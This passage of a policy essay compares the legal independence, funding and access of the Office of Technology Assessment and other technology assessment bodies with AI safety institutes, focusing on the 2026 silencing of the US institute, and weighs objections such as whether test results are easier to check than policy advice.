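The Office of Technology Assessment gets "Law" because neither party could remove its director alone.

The US and UK institutes get different marks, although no law protects the head of either one. In Britain, no public record shows a minister removing a head over a finding. In the United States, the White House pushed Collin Burns out after four days, even though he had moved across the country for the job and given up his Anthropic equity, which resolved his financial conflict of interest. A sceptic could fairly say that the British mark reflects good luck so far.

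#### Access

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the EU's AI Office are both rated "Law" for access, but OTA's board could demand only papers and testimony, while the AI Office can examine a model once it is on the market. None of the six bodies has a clear legal right to test a model before release, when testing is most useful.

The US institute has access to models from five leading developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs in 2026 to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, so a change of government can alter the terms of access as well as the institute's mission.

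#### Conflict rules

None of the bodies has every part of the last item. For example, the Act restricted outside jobs for the Office's two top officials, but outside review of its reports was only a custom. Rules for staff also do not cover the people above them. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on a suspected smuggling case. The inquiry has not established that they did. Lutnick also has authority over the US institute, and no rule for its testers would address such a question.

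### What the marks have in common

The AI institutes mostly lack the safeguards that were strongest in the older bodies. None has a legal right to publish or a board that answers to more than one party or institution, and only those in the EU and South Korea have a statute. Ministers founded most of the institutes in a hurry, and although a minister can create an office in weeks, they cannot protect it from the next minister.

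The Office of Technology Assessment had six of the eight protections in law and the Danish board had at least four, yet neither survived as a public body. Both lost that status through a yearly budget that nobody was obliged to renew. TAB has fewer legal protections than either, but one of them is a contract that secures its money for five years. That contract may explain why TAB has lasted, but so may the involvement of a member of every parliamentary group in its studies.

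The institutes are better off than the older bodies in some respects. The AI Office can fine a company that gives it false answers. The UK institute has multi-year funding, and far more of it than any of the older bodies had. Testers also give developers free help in finding flaws, which they want, and OpenAI has lobbied for the US institute. The committees that used the Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, could easily do without its advice.

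In 1995 Ron Packard argued that other agencies did the same work as the Office. That argument was harder to make against the US institute when few people outside the AI companies could test an advanced model. It is becoming easier, and the institute's opponents may soon be able to use it, because some of the bills before Congress would give similar work to private auditors or the National Security Agency.

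### Closed in 1995, silenced in 2026

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment eliminated all 200 of its jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The newspaper called the Office the first of several agencies that Republicans wanted to abolish. The most prominent of the others was the Commerce Department, which survived and now houses the US institute.

Opponents of the Office had to win votes in both chambers to close it. They gave reasons, other members answered them, and anyone could look up how each member voted. A few officials silenced the US institute by giving an instruction. The public learned of it from unnamed sources, and Congress began asking questions about two months later.

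The two bodies also lost different things. The Office's staff dispersed, but its roughly 750 publications remained available. The US institute still has staff who test models and pass results to other agencies, but the public no longer sees what they find. Transformer wrote in the summer of 2026 that the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

Stopping publication probably harms an institute's work less than closing the institute would. A developer can still fix a flaw that the institute reports privately, and one official could restart publication in a day. The Office, by contrast, has been closed for thirty years despite repeated attempts to revive it. Congress turned to the National Academies more often after 1995, but the Congressional Research Service cites an analysis that found its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level.

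An institute that keeps testing but doesn't report its findings publicly may be worse for the public than one that closes. It was public knowledge in 1996 that Congress no longer had the Office's advice. In 2026 a voter could hear, correctly, that the government tests advanced AI models and assume that someone would announce a serious problem. The loss of public reporting is also harder to campaign against while the institute exists, because officials can point out that the testing continues.

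#### What would have helped the Office

More legal independence would have done little for the Office in 1995, since it already had the right to publish, a board divided between the parties and a say in its agenda. It needed funding that lasted longer than a year. Section 12 of its Act already allowed this by letting appropriations remain available for whatever period the spending law specified.

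If Congress had funded the Office of Technology Assessment for four years at a time in 1993, the Office's opponents would have had to pass a law to take the money back. Instead, they only had to leave its funding out of a bill that had to pass anyway. The House voted in June 1995 to continue the Office's work, so a law to take back the money might well have failed there.

This protection has limits. In 1995 Congress took back $650,000 of the Office's existing money in an emergency bill that also dealt with disaster relief and the Oklahoma City bombing. Opponents could have put a larger cut into a similar bill, and the Office would have needed new money in 1997 anyway. Longer funding would have given the Office more time and a more favourable vote, which might have been enough to save it if the anger of 1995 had faded.

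#### What would have helped the institute

The US institute kept its $10 million throughout the events of June 2026, so secure funding would have made no difference. The institute needed a legal basis for publishing and a head who could rely on that legal basis.

Either protection alone would have been weak. A director who had only the right to publish could have used it and lost the job the next day, and Burns's removal two months earlier had shown how quickly that could happen. Job security alone would not have let a director refuse a lawful order to stop. If the Federation of American Scientists is right about recent Supreme Court decisions, job security for the director may be the harder of the two to obtain.

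A duty to publish by a fixed date might partly make up for that. Even a cautious acting director would have reason to publish, because staying silent would break the law and a committee could tell when a report was late. Officials could still shorten or classify the report, but doing so would leave a record.

### Objections to the comparison

#### Measurement is easier to check than policy advice

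The Office of Technology Assessment's studies involved value judgments, whereas an AI institute mostly reports how often a model completes a task or breaks a rule. Outsiders can repeat a test to check whether the tester cheated, especially if the model has open weights. An institute may therefore need less formal protection than the Office did.

The Office's history gives good reason for doubt. Ashton Carter's 1984 paper on missile defence dealt largely with a technical question, but critics still accused the staff of political motives.

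Testers also choose their methods, and that choice can change the result. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley who has co-written a paper on evaluating AI agents, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but a tester who reads every step the agent took may find a huge mistake on the way to the correct booking. One honest tester could therefore pass an agent that another would fail. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. This means a tester under pressure could choose the more lenient method without falsifying anything.

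The objection is right about published tests of open models. Eric Hartford could criticise the DeepSeek evaluation in detail because he could read it and had the models. The objection is much weaker for a closed American model that an institute tests before release with the safeguards off, because outsiders have neither the model nor the report and have to trust the tester.

#### Distance would cut testers off from secrets

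Some people have argued in print for moving the testers closer to the security agencies. MeriTalk reports that under Josh Gottheimer's bill, developers would give the National Security Agency their model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the US institute to another department, such as Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. An institute that kept its distance from both the security agencies and the companies might protect its reputation but learn very little.

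Testers need access to secrets, but the people who provide them do not need control over everything the testers write. If the US institute had a legal right to publish, it could withhold only the classified parts of a report, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1988. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal, in the report republished by Hindustan Times, that the institute was unlikely to keep sharing its findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. That is a reason to settle who controls publication before moving the testers closer to those agencies.

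Companies' trust in an institute may depend on its having some distance from the rest of the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and by May two lawsuits were still unresolved. In the same months, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with the US institute and kept giving it models. The company might have been less willing if the testers had worked for the Pentagon. But it might also have feared that refusing would make its position worse, so this is weak evidence of trust.

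The objection is still partly valid against legal compulsion. The EU's AI Office can demand answers, but the commissioner in charge still learned of some incidents from the press. An engineer who trusts a tester may mention a problem that formal questions would not have uncovered.

#### A distant body may be ignored

LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* argues that members of Congress are unlikely to value services that don't meet their most pressing needs. The OTA worked only for committees, so most members had no direct use for it. The article proposes a successor that would quickly analyse draft bills and explain new developments to members on request. The case for staying close to decision-makers is that even an excellent report makes nobody safer if no minister reads it. The UK institute, with its links to the prime minister and its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, seems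 to support that case.

LegBranch also wants the new body's director to be more independent than the Office's was, and not to serve mainly a board of powerful members. It expects this to help the body serve more of Congress and avoid gridlock. An adviser can therefore be close to the work of many politicians without any of them controlling it. The Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimates members need, is in a similar position.

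The US institute's experience in 2026 also weakens the case for closeness to government, because greater White House involvement gave the institute's tests little influence and Sean Cairncross soon lost his post.

This objection is still the hardest to answer. The British prime minister did listen to his institute, although its letter contained a warning he wanted to hear. The same letter from a more remote body might have had little effect. A right to publish would at least let others read a warning that the government did not welcome. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", and for that the public must be able to see the evidence.

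### Limits of the evidence

The comparison covers about a dozen bodies in very different political systems, and only a few of the older ones closed. One case, the Office of Technology Assessment, is enough to show that a statute does not guarantee survival. But the comparison cannot show which protection kept TAB, the Rathenau Institute and Britain's parliamentary office open, because they differ from the abolished bodies in many ways.

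Hindsight also affects the marks in the table, because we now know that Congress closed the Office and that the White House silenced the US institute. A careful observer in 1990 might have marked the Office's funding as secure, since Congress had provided it every year for sixteen years. The UK institute's several "Practice" marks may likewise look too generous in a few years.

#### The reputation of abolished bodies

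People tend to remember a closed body for its best work. In Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025), the law professor Ryan Calo calls the Office "an impartial repository of interdisciplinary experts" who could advise Congress before special interests had grown around a technology. This description may be fair to much of the Office's work, but it omits Jim Sasser's 1979 complaints about mediocre studies in a warehouse.

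Some praise is also inaccurate. Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* credits the Office with "recommendations for dealing with digital problems", although the Office customarily made no recommendations. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1995 that the Office produced about 50 highly respected studies a year. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 publications of all kinds over the Office's lifetime, or roughly 34 a year. The newspaper's figure may be right for the Office's last years, but it cannot be the average over its lifetime.

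Technology assessment bodies that survive get less published praise than those that were abolished. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has produced short briefings for decades, but few people outside Parliament write about it. A reader who relies on published opinion could conclude that the abolished bodies were better, when their closure may only have prompted more people to praise them.

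#### Three years is a short record

The oldest AI institutes are three years old, and several of the older bodies would have given a misleading impression at that age. The Office of Technology Assessment was accused of working for Edward Kennedy. TAB was at the end of a trial contract, Britain's parliamentary office depended on donations, and the Act that made the Danish board self-governing was still years away. Someone judging their prospects then would probably not have expected the American office, which had a strong statute, to be one of the two that closed.

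The institutes also influence one another, and most depend on the same few American developers, so ten institutes can't be counted as ten independent cases. Nearly all the evidence about political pressure on the US institute since 2025 comes from one administration, much of it from officials who spoke anonymously and had their own reasons to talk. Historians of the Office of Technology Assessment can use roll-call votes, hearings and memoirs. Most of the equivalent documents for 2026 are still in government files, and the Democratic committees that take over in January may be the first outsiders to see them.
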